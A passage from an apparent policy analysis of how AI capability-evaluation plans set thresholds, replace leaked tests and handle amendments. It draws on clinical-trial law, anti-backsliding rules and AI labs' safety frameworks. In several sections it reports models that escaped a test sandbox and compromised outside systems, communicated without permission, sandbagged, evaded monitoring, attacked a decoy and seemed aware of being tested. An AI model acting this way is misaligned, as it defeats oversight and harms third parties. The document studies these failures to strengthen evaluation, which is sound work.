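Cost and speed can still separate models that succeed in every run. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with any true success rate above about 78%, so Zero Energy can't rank the two Astra models by success. But Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

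An old test can also reveal faults, because if a new model does badly on tasks its predecessors nearly always solved, the harness may be broken or the model may be deliberately underperforming. OpenAI found that, when pushed to evade monitoring, Astra could do this without being detected.

### Carrying the threshold to a new test

Testers can estimate how much harder the new tasks are by giving the same model old and new ones. A common method in educational testing, based on the Rasch model, works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It assumes that harder tasks reduce every model's odds by the same factor:

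new threshold odds = old threshold odds × (model's odds on new tasks / model's odds on old tasks)

If a model solves 40% of the old tasks and 20% of the new ones, its odds of success fall from 0.67 to 0.25, which is 37.5% as high. Applying the same ratio to the old threshold of 20%, which has odds of 0.25, gives odds of 0.094, so the equivalent threshold on the new tasks is a success rate of 8.6%.

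One way to get these figures is to include some old tasks in the new test, but old tasks have had the most time to leak. If a leak raises the model's score on them from a real 30% to a measured 40%, the threshold falls from 12.7% to 8.6% and the test becomes too strict. A fault that lowers the score from a real 40% to a measured 30% is more dangerous, because it raises the threshold from 8.6% to 12.7% and some dangerous models will get clearance.

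The alternative is to run older models on both complete tests. This fails when a model scores 0% or 100%, because the odds are then zero or infinite. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench therefore can't be used, which leaves Sol. Sol's scores would convert a 50% threshold on the original to 1.6% on the newer version, or 3.4% using the run with fewer limits. Even a model that failed every task would need 190 or 86 independent tasks, respectively, to be cleared at the 5% level, and the newer test has only 20 flaws.

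Linking also carries over the old threshold, including any mistake in it. If harmless models keep being denied clearance because the threshold is too low for the threat, they will also be denied clearance on a harder test with a linked threshold. The parties then need to derive a new threshold from the threat.

Evaluators can ask experts to help set thresholds for a new test, as OpenAI did for several new biology tests. It surveyed 14 outside specialists and held internal discussions, but still called the thresholds preliminary and difficult to set. Experts are not always good at judging what AI models will find hard. Irregular grouped its FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, but Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges and 30% of the "medium" ones. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

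A human baseline lets evaluators base a threshold on measurement instead of opinion, but good baselines are expensive. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI tested 12 experts with PhDs and used their 80th-percentile score as the threshold. With only 12 people, there is a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all of them fall below the true 80th percentile for such experts. Matching human experts also doesn't show how much a model would help an attacker, so somebody still has to judge that.

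Since each method can go wrong, a cautious plan would set the threshold in two ways and use the lower figure. The experts should give their answers before any model attempts the new test.

### A rule to write in advance

Replacing leaked tasks is much easier if a team writes the reserve tasks at the same time as the originals. Suppose it writes 600 break-in tasks and divides them at random into three sets of 200. Each set then represents the same pool of tasks, so the 20% threshold applies to all three without any need to link their scores.

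The reserve must not be used to retest a model that has failed, since that would nearly double the risk of false clearance, as reporting the lower of two scores does. Lowering the limit on the second set from 30 to 26 keeps the total risk at 4.9%.

A randomly chosen reserve of tasks doesn't help with saturation, because those tasks are just as easy as the ones in use. The parties need to start building a harder successor early. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. After GPT-5.6 Sol, the next models tested on it solved it every time. The figures in the rule below are illustrative.

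| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Sealed reserve | A party other than the developer keeps two of the three sets. A set stops being sealed as soon as any model attempts one of its tasks. |
| Trigger for a leak | Testers find the tasks online, or a model recites one. They switch to the next sealed set. The limit is 30, or 26 for a model that already has a score on the old set. |
| Early warning of saturation | A model solves 20 of the 200 tasks. The parties start work on a harder successor and agree on its threshold before any model attempts it. |
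| Trigger for saturation | Three models in a row score above 30, though further tests place them below the dangerous level. The successor counts from the next model onwards. |
| Overlap | Three reference models take both versions before the switch, and the next two new models take both after it. Other evidence must place at least one reference model above the dangerous level. If the successor would clear that model, nobody may use it. |
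| Fallback | If no successor is ready, nobody may clear a model on this test until the parties have agreed an amendment. |

The saturation trigger depends on further tests because three high scores in a row could also mean that the three models are dangerous. In that case the test is working, and replacing it would hide the danger. During the overlap, a model can be cleared only on the basis of the successor test, but an unexpectedly low score on the old test blocks clearance until the testers have found the cause.

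A sealed reserve can leak even if nobody opens it, because simulated networks run real software and researchers keep publishing flaws in that software. A model trained a year later may have been trained on reports of weaknesses that were unknown when the reserve was sealed. The plan should therefore give each reserve set an expiry date, perhaps 12 months after it was written. After that, testers would have to update the software and use reference models to check that the tasks' difficulty has not changed.

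## Classifying unplanned changes and acting on urgent hazards

Some changes will fit none of the rules in an evaluation plan. Testers may find an unforeseen bug in the grader, or a model may do something dangerous that no task measures. If every such change needed a full renegotiation, people would make the small ones informally, but if none did, somebody could change the threshold by email. Clinical trial law classifies changes by the harm they could do, and it lets researchers act before getting approval when participants are in danger.

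### How trial law sorts changes

*Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) governs drug trials in the European Union. It defines a substantial modification as any change after authorisation that is likely to substantially affect participants' safety or rights, or the reliability and robustness of the data. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, needs approval before making such a change. One country leads the assessment. It has six days to check that the application is complete and 38 days to assess it, and each country involved then has five days to announce a decision. The total is 49 days if nobody asks a question, and questions can add a month or more. If a country misses the five-day limit, the lead country's conclusion counts as its decision.

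According to the European Commission's *Clinical Trials Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 Questions & Answers* (2025), the sponsor enters a smaller change in the EU database if it matters for supervising the trial. The sponsor can make other smaller changes without telling the authorities at the time.

New UK clinical trial rules took effect on 28 April 2026. *Clinical trials for medicines*, guidance from the UK medicines regulator (MHRA), describes three classes of modification. Substantial modifications have almost the same definition as in EU law and need approval. The sponsor only has to report a "modification of an important detail", such as new contact details, and only has to record a minor modification, such as a different way of transporting samples.

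Substantial modifications take one of two routes. Under Route A, the regulator, the ethics committee or both review the change, and the sponsor gets a joint decision within 35 days, after a completeness check of up to seven days. Under Route B, the regulator checks whether the change is on a published list and normally approves it automatically within 14 days. The list, MHRA's *Route B substantial modifications* (2026), includes a new primary objective, new measurements for the main outcome and design changes that greatly affect the statistics. During a pilot, the MHRA processed Route B applications in seven days on average.

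The regulator can check these changes lightly because they pose little new danger to patients and an ethics committee may still review them, on the slower timetable. An AI evaluation plan shouldn't copy the list, because changes to scoring and analysis are where post hoc rationalisation is most likely.

In the United States, the FDA's rules in the *Code of Federal Regulations* require a protocol amendment for changes that significantly affect participants' safety or, in later phases, the scope or scientific quality of the study, such as adding or dropping a control group. The sponsor can go ahead without waiting for the FDA's answer once it has sent the agency the change and the ethics committee, known there as a review board, has approved it. Researchers need the board's prior approval even for small changes. UW–Madison's *Changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects* explains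 that the only exception is a change made to remove such a hazard.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve a major change | Each country involved | Medicines regulator, ethics committee or both | Review board; the FDA only has to receive it |
| Time limit without questions | 49 days | 42 days | None fixed |
| Smaller changes | Report some, record the rest | Report some, record the rest | Review board approves |

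### Three borderline cases

Official guidance is most useful where a change could fall into either of two classes. The Health Research Authority's *Update to amendment terminology* treats a longer trial as an important detail, which the sponsor merely reports, but only if participants don't take the drug for longer and the monitoring and the definition of the trial's end stay the same. The same distinction works for an AI test. Starting the run two weeks late doesn't change how the model is tested, so it only needs reporting. Extending the tuning period from 10 to 15 working days gives testers more time for elicitation and could raise the score, so it needs approval.

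A change of sponsor also counts only as an important detail, unless it requires new insurance arrangements or changes to study documents beyond the sponsor's name, in which case it is substantial. If another company takes over running an AI test, the parties should likewise check what changes besides the name, such as the servers or the people grading it.

In the third example, how a change is classified depends on the reason for it. For trials of a drug already authorised in the UK and used as authorised, the October 2025 draft of the MHRA's list puts a change in the number of planned safety contacts with participants under Route B, but the same change goes through Route A if the sponsor is responding to a new safety concern. An AI evaluation plan can also classify changes by their reasons. Reading 40 transcripts instead of 20 is a minor change if the tester just has spare time, but if the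 tester suspects that the model is deliberately underperforming, the other parties need to hear about that suspicion before anyone clears the model.

### Acting before approval

All three legal systems let researchers protect participants before anyone has approved the change. The European Union's rule on urgent safety measures requires the sponsor and the investigator to do so when an unexpected event is likely to seriously affect the balance of benefit and risk. The sponsor must then notify the countries involved within seven days of the measures. The UK now also allows seven days, up from three under its older rules. The FDA's rule covers an "apparent immediate hazard" and sets no number of days, but UW–Madison gives its researchers five business days for device studies and 14 for others. ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), allows investigators to depart from the protocol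 to remove an immediate hazard. They must tell the sponsor promptly, and the ethics committee must receive an account of the hazard, the change and any amendment that follows.

Acting first doesn't remove the need for approval. Under the EU's rule, the sponsor must still apply through the ordinary procedure if the measure amounts to a substantial modification. In the UK, temporarily halting a trial is a substantial modification, and restarting it is another, even if the protocol stays the same.

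The exception is also limited to removing the hazard. In a 2008 letter about cancer trials, the US health department (HHS) wrote that when new risks require changes to the consent form, researchers generally need the review board's approval first. They can act at once to remove an immediate hazard, but they can't enrol new patients until they have updated the consent form.

The World Health Organization's Solidarity trial of COVID-19 treatments shows how a halt can work. In May 2020, its organisers paused the hydroxychloroquine arm because of the same Lancet study that led the UK regulator to challenge RECOVERY. The trial's monitoring committee then examined deaths among Solidarity's own patients and found no reason to change the protocol. On 3 June, nine days after announcing the pause, WHO announced that the arm would continue. Two weeks later it closed the arm for good because the drug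 wasn't reducing deaths. The Lancet study turned out to be unreliable, but the pause did little harm because the organisers had changed neither the outcome measure nor the analysis and could resume where they had stopped.

Regulators don't appear to publish how often sponsors misuse these exceptions or report their use late. The lack of figures doesn't show that misuse is rare, because urgent measures that sponsors never report are hard to count. People designing similar exceptions for AI tests therefore have to reason from incentives.

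### Classes for an AI evaluation plan

For an AI plan, the test is whether a change could alter the decision or the reliability of the result. The table shows how this test applies to the invented plan of 200 break-in tasks.

| Change | Could it alter the decision or the reliability of the result? | Class and action |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error in the title of a task | No | Minor: correct and record it |
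| New person in charge of the run | No, but the parties need to know whom to ask | Notifiable: tell all parties within five working days |
| Typing error in the clearance limit | Yes | Substantial: get approval first |
| Grader fix that the plan didn't foresee | Yes | Substantial: get approval, then regrade every attempt |
| Move to another company's servers | Yes, the host can affect scores | Substantial: get approval after a bridging study |
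| New harness outside the pre-authorised scope | Yes | Substantial: get approval after a bridging study |
| Changed threshold | Yes | Substantial: get approval first |
| New hazard, such as a model attacking a system outside the test | Yes | Urgent: stop the run, tell all parties within a day and apply for approval of any lasting change within seven days |

The two typing errors are in different classes because an error's importance doesn't depend on how much text it affects. If the signed plan gives the limit as 33 instead of 30, a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% has a 12% chance of clearance instead of 4.3%. Correcting the number is obviously right, but it changes which models pass, so everyone who signed the plan should see the correction.

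The medical lists are a poor guide for the server move. The Health Research Authority counts changes in technical equipment as minor, which is sensible for a freezer or a printer but not for the servers that run an AI model.

The word "could" also matters, because a change's class should depend on what it could do to any model. Suppose the grader has been rejecting correct answers that end with a full stop. A model with 27 successes gains five when testers fix the bug, and loses its clearance. A team whose model has 12 successes might call the same fix minor, since five more would not change the decision. But the team has to know the score to say so, and if teams may classify changes that way, they will find it easiest to skip review when they like the result.

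UK sponsors classify their own changes, and the MHRA can audit them. If a change doesn't qualify for Route B, the MHRA moves the application to Route A. An application with several changes qualifies for Route B only if all of them do. An AI evaluation plan could adopt both ideas by giving a bundle of changes the class of its most serious change and using the higher class when the parties disagree.

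The EU's rule on missed deadlines is a poor model for AI evaluation plans. Under that rule, a country that doesn't respond accepts a conclusion that another authority has already reached. An AI plan may have only one outside reviewer, so if silence counted as consent, a developer could gain approval by sending a long document the evening before a holiday. The old plan should stay in force until the reviewer answers. To keep this fair, the reviewer's deadline should be much shorter than 49 days, perhaps five working days.

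### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a difficult set of hacking problems, with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure the models' full ability. The models escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but Astra did not.

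The hazard came partly from the test. Of the 898 problems, 198 had not been solved by any of OpenAI's models before the incident, and some may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the models discussed with one another, without permission, during the incident. Many evaluation plans would check for impossible tasks to keep the score valid. Here the check would also have removed one reason for the models to look for answers elsewhere.

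In response, OpenAI disabled the research model and stopped many research workloads, then decided for each one whether it could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the incident and to early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that it described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's safety framework had already committed it to pause at the Critical level, so the pause was partly planned and partly an emergency response.

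The next table compares the main events with what a plan using the classes above would have required.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What an agreed plan would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw models communicating without permission and reaching the internet | Stop the affected runs and tell all parties within a day |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI opened a security incident, fixed part of the problem and resumed hacking tests | Approval to restart, from people who had seen the May reports |
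| 10–13 July | Models compromised Hugging Face's systems | No run should have been active |
| 19–21 July | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, notify Hugging Face and disclose its role | The same, plus a ban on using scores from the affected runs for clearance |
| Late July and August | OpenAI paused some training and tightened its controls | Written conditions for each restart |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted a large training run | Approval of the restart as a substantial change |
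| 1–3 September | OpenAI published results from a new test for two models | Agreement on scoring and a pass mark before either model took it |

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, two days after the alert and well within the seven days that trial law allows, but about eight weeks after the first observations in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the earlier signs were. The EU's seven-day period runs from the date of the protective measures, so it would not have started in May. For an AI plan, the period should start when anyone working on the test first sees the hazard.

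The restart in early July was the most damaging step. OpenAI had removed one known route and rebuilt the affected service, but it resumed testing without understanding the wider problem. The UK's requirement for separate approval to restart a halted trial addresses this situation. It obliges somebody to ask why the halt was necessary and whether the cause has gone, though it doesn't guarantee a better decision.

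OpenAI has since written down some of what was missing, including who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In an evaluation plan, this rule would count as a planned adaptation. It also puts the burden of proof on the people who want the run to continue.

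### The test that followed

OpenAI then built a test modelled on the incident. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and added a decoy, which the model was not supposed to attack, to the surrounding test system. The OpenAI system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards and at maximum reasoning effort, made a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of attempts. Astra made no such attacks and legitimately solved 1.3% of the problems.

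Sol took part in the actual incident, so its high score shows that the test can detect the behaviour in a model known to have it. This is a strength of the test because a zero from Astra would mean much less if every model had scored zero.

But OpenAI chose the tasks, the decoy and the definition of an attack after the incident. It also published three different figures for Sol within three days: 56% in its announcement, 55.4% in the system card two days later, and 48% in its launch post for what appears to be the same test. The difference doesn't affect the comparison with Astra, but it would matter if clearance depended on a limit of 50%. An agreed plan would have fixed the reasoning effort and the scoring so that only one figure counted.

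A plan would also have set the number of attempts. Even if a model makes no attacks in 300 independent attempts, its true attack rate could still be as high as 1%. OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services and doesn't show that Astra will stay within every limit in real use. It says it didn't create training exercises to match the test, although its training penalises cheating in general.

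The system card also describes AISI's own test, which simulated hard hacking evaluations where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts (12%), compared with 0% in the developer's test, which was inspired by the same kind of incident. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the situation might be simulated, so it might behave differently with real targets.

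Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the incident, as saying that the fall to nearly zero suggests "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI suppressing particular behaviours and leaving the underlying drives in place. The test can't show whether he is right, because a model trained out of one bad habit and a model with better judgement could both score zero. It also can't rule out that Astra behaved well because it knew it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Astra showed signs of knowing this in about half its attempts at maximum effort, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's own tests were not substantial evidence either way.

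Testing quickly was still right. Six weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the first results, less than the 49 days the EU's procedure allows for a single amendment. An emergency test can provide a warning long before the parties agree on what counts as passing. Until then, the plan should let a bad result block clearance but not let a good result count towards it. Under that rule, Sol's 55.4% would have counted immediately, while Astra's zero would have had to wait for an agreed pass mark, and preferably for a version of the test written by somebody else.

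### Keeping the emergency route narrow

If emergency changes can skip approval, people may label other changes as emergencies. A developer could stop a run that is going badly, blame a hazard and start again. Suppose the developer allows itself at most one restart, which it uses if the model has solved 21 or more of the first 100 tasks, and discards those results. A model with a true solve rate of exactly 20% would then be cleared about 6.2% of the time instead of 4.3%. Each further restart would increase that probability.

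The remedy is to limit what testers may do in an emergency. They may stop a run, isolate a model, add monitoring or add a test that can block clearance but not grant it. They may not remove a task, raise the limit, change the grader or clear a model. Completed attempts stay on the record, and a resumed run continues from where it stopped. If the hazard has made those attempts unreliable, discarding them is a substantial change and needs the usual approval. A model whose test has stopped stays uncleared, so a developer can't get it cleared by declaring the test too dangerous to finish.

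Added protection can also be abused, for instance by an outside tester who keeps finding reasons to delay a release. It also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. A review within seven days would limit the damage. The person who declared the emergency would have to show the others what they saw, and the others would decide whether to keep, change or lift the measure.

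Late reporting should also have a consequence, because a developer that hides a hazard for eight weeks gains eight weeks of uninterrupted work. The plan could state that test runs made after the developer first saw the hazard and before it reported it can't count toward clearance. The developer would then have to repeat those tests, and would lose more time by hiding the hazard than by reporting it on the first day.

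## Rules that allow only stricter changes

In an emergency, testers may add a test that blocks clearance, but they may not remove one. A ratchet rule extends this to every change, so the parties can make a plan stricter but never looser. Nobody then has to judge whether a developer's reasons for a change are sincere. But the rule can leave the parties stuck with a bad test, and people often can't tell which of two plans is stricter.

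### The statistical case

Suppose a plan clears a model only if it passes every test, and passing means scoring at or below the limit. Let A be the event that a dangerous model passes all the existing tests, and B the event that it passes a new one. Once the parties add the new test, the model needs both:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Adding a test can't raise the chance of false clearance, because any run that passes the longer list of tests also passes the shorter one. This holds even if the tests overlap or the person adding the new one has already seen the scores. A developer who picks a test because its model will pass gains nothing, since the model still has to pass the others. Lowering the limit on an existing test is safe for the same reason.

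Replacing a test carries no such guarantee. A model with a true success rate of 20% passes the invented break-in test 4.3% of the time. If the developer replaces that test with one the model would pass half the time, the chance of false clearance rises to 50%. Adding a test can also make false clearance more likely if the parties change how they combine the results. For example, requiring a model to pass any four of five tests is never stricter than requiring it to pass all of the original four.

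Under a rule that allows only stricter changes, evaluators can add tests but not remove them, so each new test makes a safe model less likely to be cleared. If five independent tests each wrongly flag a safe model 10% of the time, the model passes all five with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the plan flags it 41% of the time. With ten tests, the plan flags it 65% of the time.

Larger tests reduce false alarms. If a model's true rate is 10%, half the dangerous level, five tests of 120 tasks, each with a limit of 16, would flag it about 38% of the time, while five tests of 190 tasks, each with a limit of 28, would flag it about 7% of the time. A single test of either size clears a model at the 20% threshold about 4% of the time, and the larger test is less likely to clear a model at 25%. A crude ratchet might still forbid the larger test, because the pass mark rises from 13.3% of tasks to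 14.7%.

### Deciding which plan is stricter

A new harness can be stricter for one model and laxer for another, as METR's comparison of its old and new testing software suggested.

Thresholds are just as hard to compare when the tasks change. Suppose the parties halve the threshold from 20% to 10% but also switch to the harder tasks in the earlier example, where 20% on the old tasks corresponded to 8.6% on the new ones. The new threshold is therefore laxer. With 200 tasks and a limit of 12, testers would clear a model at the old threshold about 12% of the time, up from 4.3%. For tests that a model passes by scoring high, such as tests of whether it refuses dangerous requests, the parties should check whether a higher pass mark comes with easier tasks.

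A ratchet therefore needs a definition of "no looser", and the best one depends on the change.

| Definition of "no looser" | Best suited to | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The plan keeps every old test and limit | Added tests | Nobody can retire a saturated or broken test |
| The chance of clearance is no higher for any model at or above the threshold | New limits, or more tasks from the same pool | It can't compare different kinds of task |
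| The new plan flags every reference model that the old plan flagged | New tasks, harnesses and graders | It depends on a few models, and on luck |
| For a set period, a model must pass both plans | Any change | Testing costs more, and safe models fail more often |

The reference-model definition is the most practical when the tasks change, but it depends on the choice of models. Five models at exactly 20% would be a poor choice, because even a rerun of the old plan would clear at least one of them by chance about one time in five. Using five models at 25% avoids that problem but can miss a serious loosening. If the parties raised the limit from 30 to 37, the new plan would still flag all five about nine times in ten, but the chance of clearing a model at 20% would rise from 4.3% to 33%. Besides checking which models each plan flags, the parties should therefore compare the reference models'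 scores in a bridging study and recalculate the limit.

### Anti-backsliding laws

The US Clean Water Act has included a ratchet since 1987. Factories and sewage works need a permit that limits what they discharge into rivers and lakes. When a permit comes up for renewal, the regulator generally may not set a weaker limit than before. Congress allowed several exceptions, including these:

- The operator has materially altered the plant since the last permit.
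- New information would have justified a weaker limit at the time. Revised regulations, guidance and test methods don't count as new information.
- The regulator made a technical mistake or misread the law when setting a limit case by case.
- Events outside the operator's control make a weaker limit necessary, and there is no reasonable remedy.
- The operator installed the required equipment and ran it properly, but still couldn't meet the limit.

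Even then, the regulator may not allow a discharge that would breach the water quality standard for the river or lake. An AI evaluation plan that copied the exclusion of new test methods would stop a developer from citing a new harness or grader to justify a higher threshold.

Another US law prevents the Energy Department from weakening efficiency standards for appliances. In January 2001, the department published a standard that required new central air conditioners to be about 30% more efficient. Before that standard took effect, the next administration replaced it with one that required a 20% improvement. In 2004, a federal appeals court ruled that the ban on weakening a standard applied from the day the standard was published, so the stricter standard stood.

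A rule that allows only stricter changes can outlast a change of government if a court enforces it, but courts can't enforce a voluntary evaluation plan unless the parties write it as a contract. The ruling also gives officials a reason to publish modest standards, because they can't withdraw an ambitious one that proves to be a mistake. It is hard to know how often this happens, since nobody records the stricter limit an official would otherwise have chosen.

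### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has had nine versions, but no general rule that allows only stricter changes. The 2023 version matched levels of AI capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. The table sorts the main later changes by whether they appear to make the policy stricter or looser.

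| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A general argument for safety replaced tests named in advance; the testing interval went from three months to six | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders | |
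| 3.0, February 2026 | No more pause commitment; stronger security became a recommendation | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, some outside review |
| 3.1, April 2026 | | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | Anthropic's oversight trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons (direction unclear) | |
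| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold; fewer staff need to see unredacted reports | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report |

The 2024 revision shows that it can be hard to judge whether loosening a rule is justified. Anthropic disclosed in its update log that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It then doubled the interval to six months, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed elicitation. This argument is reasonable, but a three-day delay doesn't by itself justify another three months. A rule that allowed only stricter changes would have blocked the extension, and Anthropic would have had to find more testers or keep rushing.

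Version 2.2 loosened the third level's security standard the same month Anthropic first activated that level's safeguards. According to the changelog, Anthropic reasoned that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. That may be right, but outsiders have more reason to doubt a change made just before the requirement applies.

### What version 3.0 changed

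Besides dropping the pause commitment, version 3.0 removed the tiers of safeguards for more distant capability levels, which Anthropic had left largely undefined. It moved protection against theft by states into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also merged two thresholds for AI research into one. The lower threshold concerned a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and reaching it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

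In return, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. It did not treat the goals as binding, but it would publicly grade its progress toward them. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards if it could do so at similar cost.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial hadn't settled the matter, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, Anthropic thought the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It said it could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but that this would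 have undermined the policy's purpose.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research centre GovAI, give the further reason that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one could have forced an expensive pause. They also point out that the old commitments were always conditional. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the 2024 version widened this to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

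Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they preferred openness about real constraints to promises that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like the risk reports.

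### Changing a threshold when models are close to it

Version 3.4 reworded the threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain. Anthropic specified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. It reasoned that the threshold was meant to detect runaway acceleration.

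The rewording took effect on 8 July 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week later. METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

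None of this shows that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid reaching it. In a filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the reworded threshold, based on what it expected from future models. But if the new wording had applied only to later models, there would have been no reason to ask whether the timing suited Anthropic.

Later that month, Anthropic also showed that a company can slow down without a binding promise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the company's latest safety steps, which include delaying training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, voluntary and unilateral. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

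*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after it announced the delay. Investors apparently didn't expect the delay to ruin the company, though share prices move for many reasons. But Anthropic can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and a ratchet or a pause commitment is meant to prevent that.

### Clauses about rivals

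Two of Anthropic's main rivals had openly made their commitments conditional a year before version 3.0. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

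Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, but it doesn't set out conditions like OpenAI's.

In Anthropic's version 3.4, comparisons with rivals mainly add to the company's commitments. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or soon will, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If all the developers of such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to match them.

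OpenAI's clause has the clearest limits on loosening, but its minimum standard depends on how safe the rival is. If every company needed only to be slightly safer than the least careful one, that company would effectively set the standard for all.

Competition should not affect the thresholds in an evaluation plan. A rival's release may change the consequences of holding a model back, but it doesn't change whether the model can break into networks. The parties could agree that a developer may release an uncleared model in that situation if it puts its reasons on record. They should not raise the threshold and then describe the model as cleared.

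### California's duty to explain changes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require changes to be stricter, so a developer can weaken its framework and still comply if it explains why. Because it has 30 days to publish, it can also release a model under the new rules before explaining the change.

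Anthropic's policy sets a shorter deadline, requiring the company to publish each version by the day it takes effect and list the differences. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also lists a section on policy changes, with separate entries for the two revised thresholds.

The legal duty to justify changes under SB 53 may not cover a company's voluntary policy, which is the document outsiders watch most closely. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework to meet its legal obligations. A company with two such documents could weaken the voluntary policy without justifying the change under SB 53, as long as it left the compliance framework the same. An evaluation plan should avoid this by naming one document as the agreed text.

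### How a ratchet changes behaviour

The best argument for allowing only stricter changes is that developers gain nothing by inventing reasons to loosen a plan. If a model has just missed clearance, its developer can't save the release by arguing for a higher limit, so the developer has more reason to work on safeguards. The rule also protects testers inside the company, who can refuse a request to loosen the plan without accusing anyone of bad faith.

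But a developer that can never withdraw a promise will be careful about what it promises. It may agree to one easy test instead of three demanding ones, and a rule that allows only stricter changes then protects a weak plan. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy suggests a balance. It dropped promises about safeguards that Anthropic didn't yet know how to build, but kept such a rule for those it already had, promising to keep its ASL-3 protections "equally or more robust". A company can make that kind of promise more easily because it has already done much of the work.

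A ratchet also gives developers more reason to dispute the measurements. A developer that can't loosen the limit may argue that a high score is ambiguous or that a faulty task caused it. Williams and Freund describe this incentive in Anthropic's old policy. It is a serious problem for an evaluation plan because the calculations depend on honest scoring. A plan with a ratchet therefore needs tighter rules on elicitation and scoring than one without.

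A strict ratchet also forbids correcting mistakes that make a plan harder to pass than intended. If somebody typed a limit of 13 instead of 30 in the break-in plan, a model with a true rate of 10% would be cleared only about 6% of the time instead of 99%. The Clean Water Act's exception for technical mistakes exists for cases like this. Tests added after false alarms about new hazards could also accumulate, because nobody may remove them.

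### Alternatives to a strict ratchet

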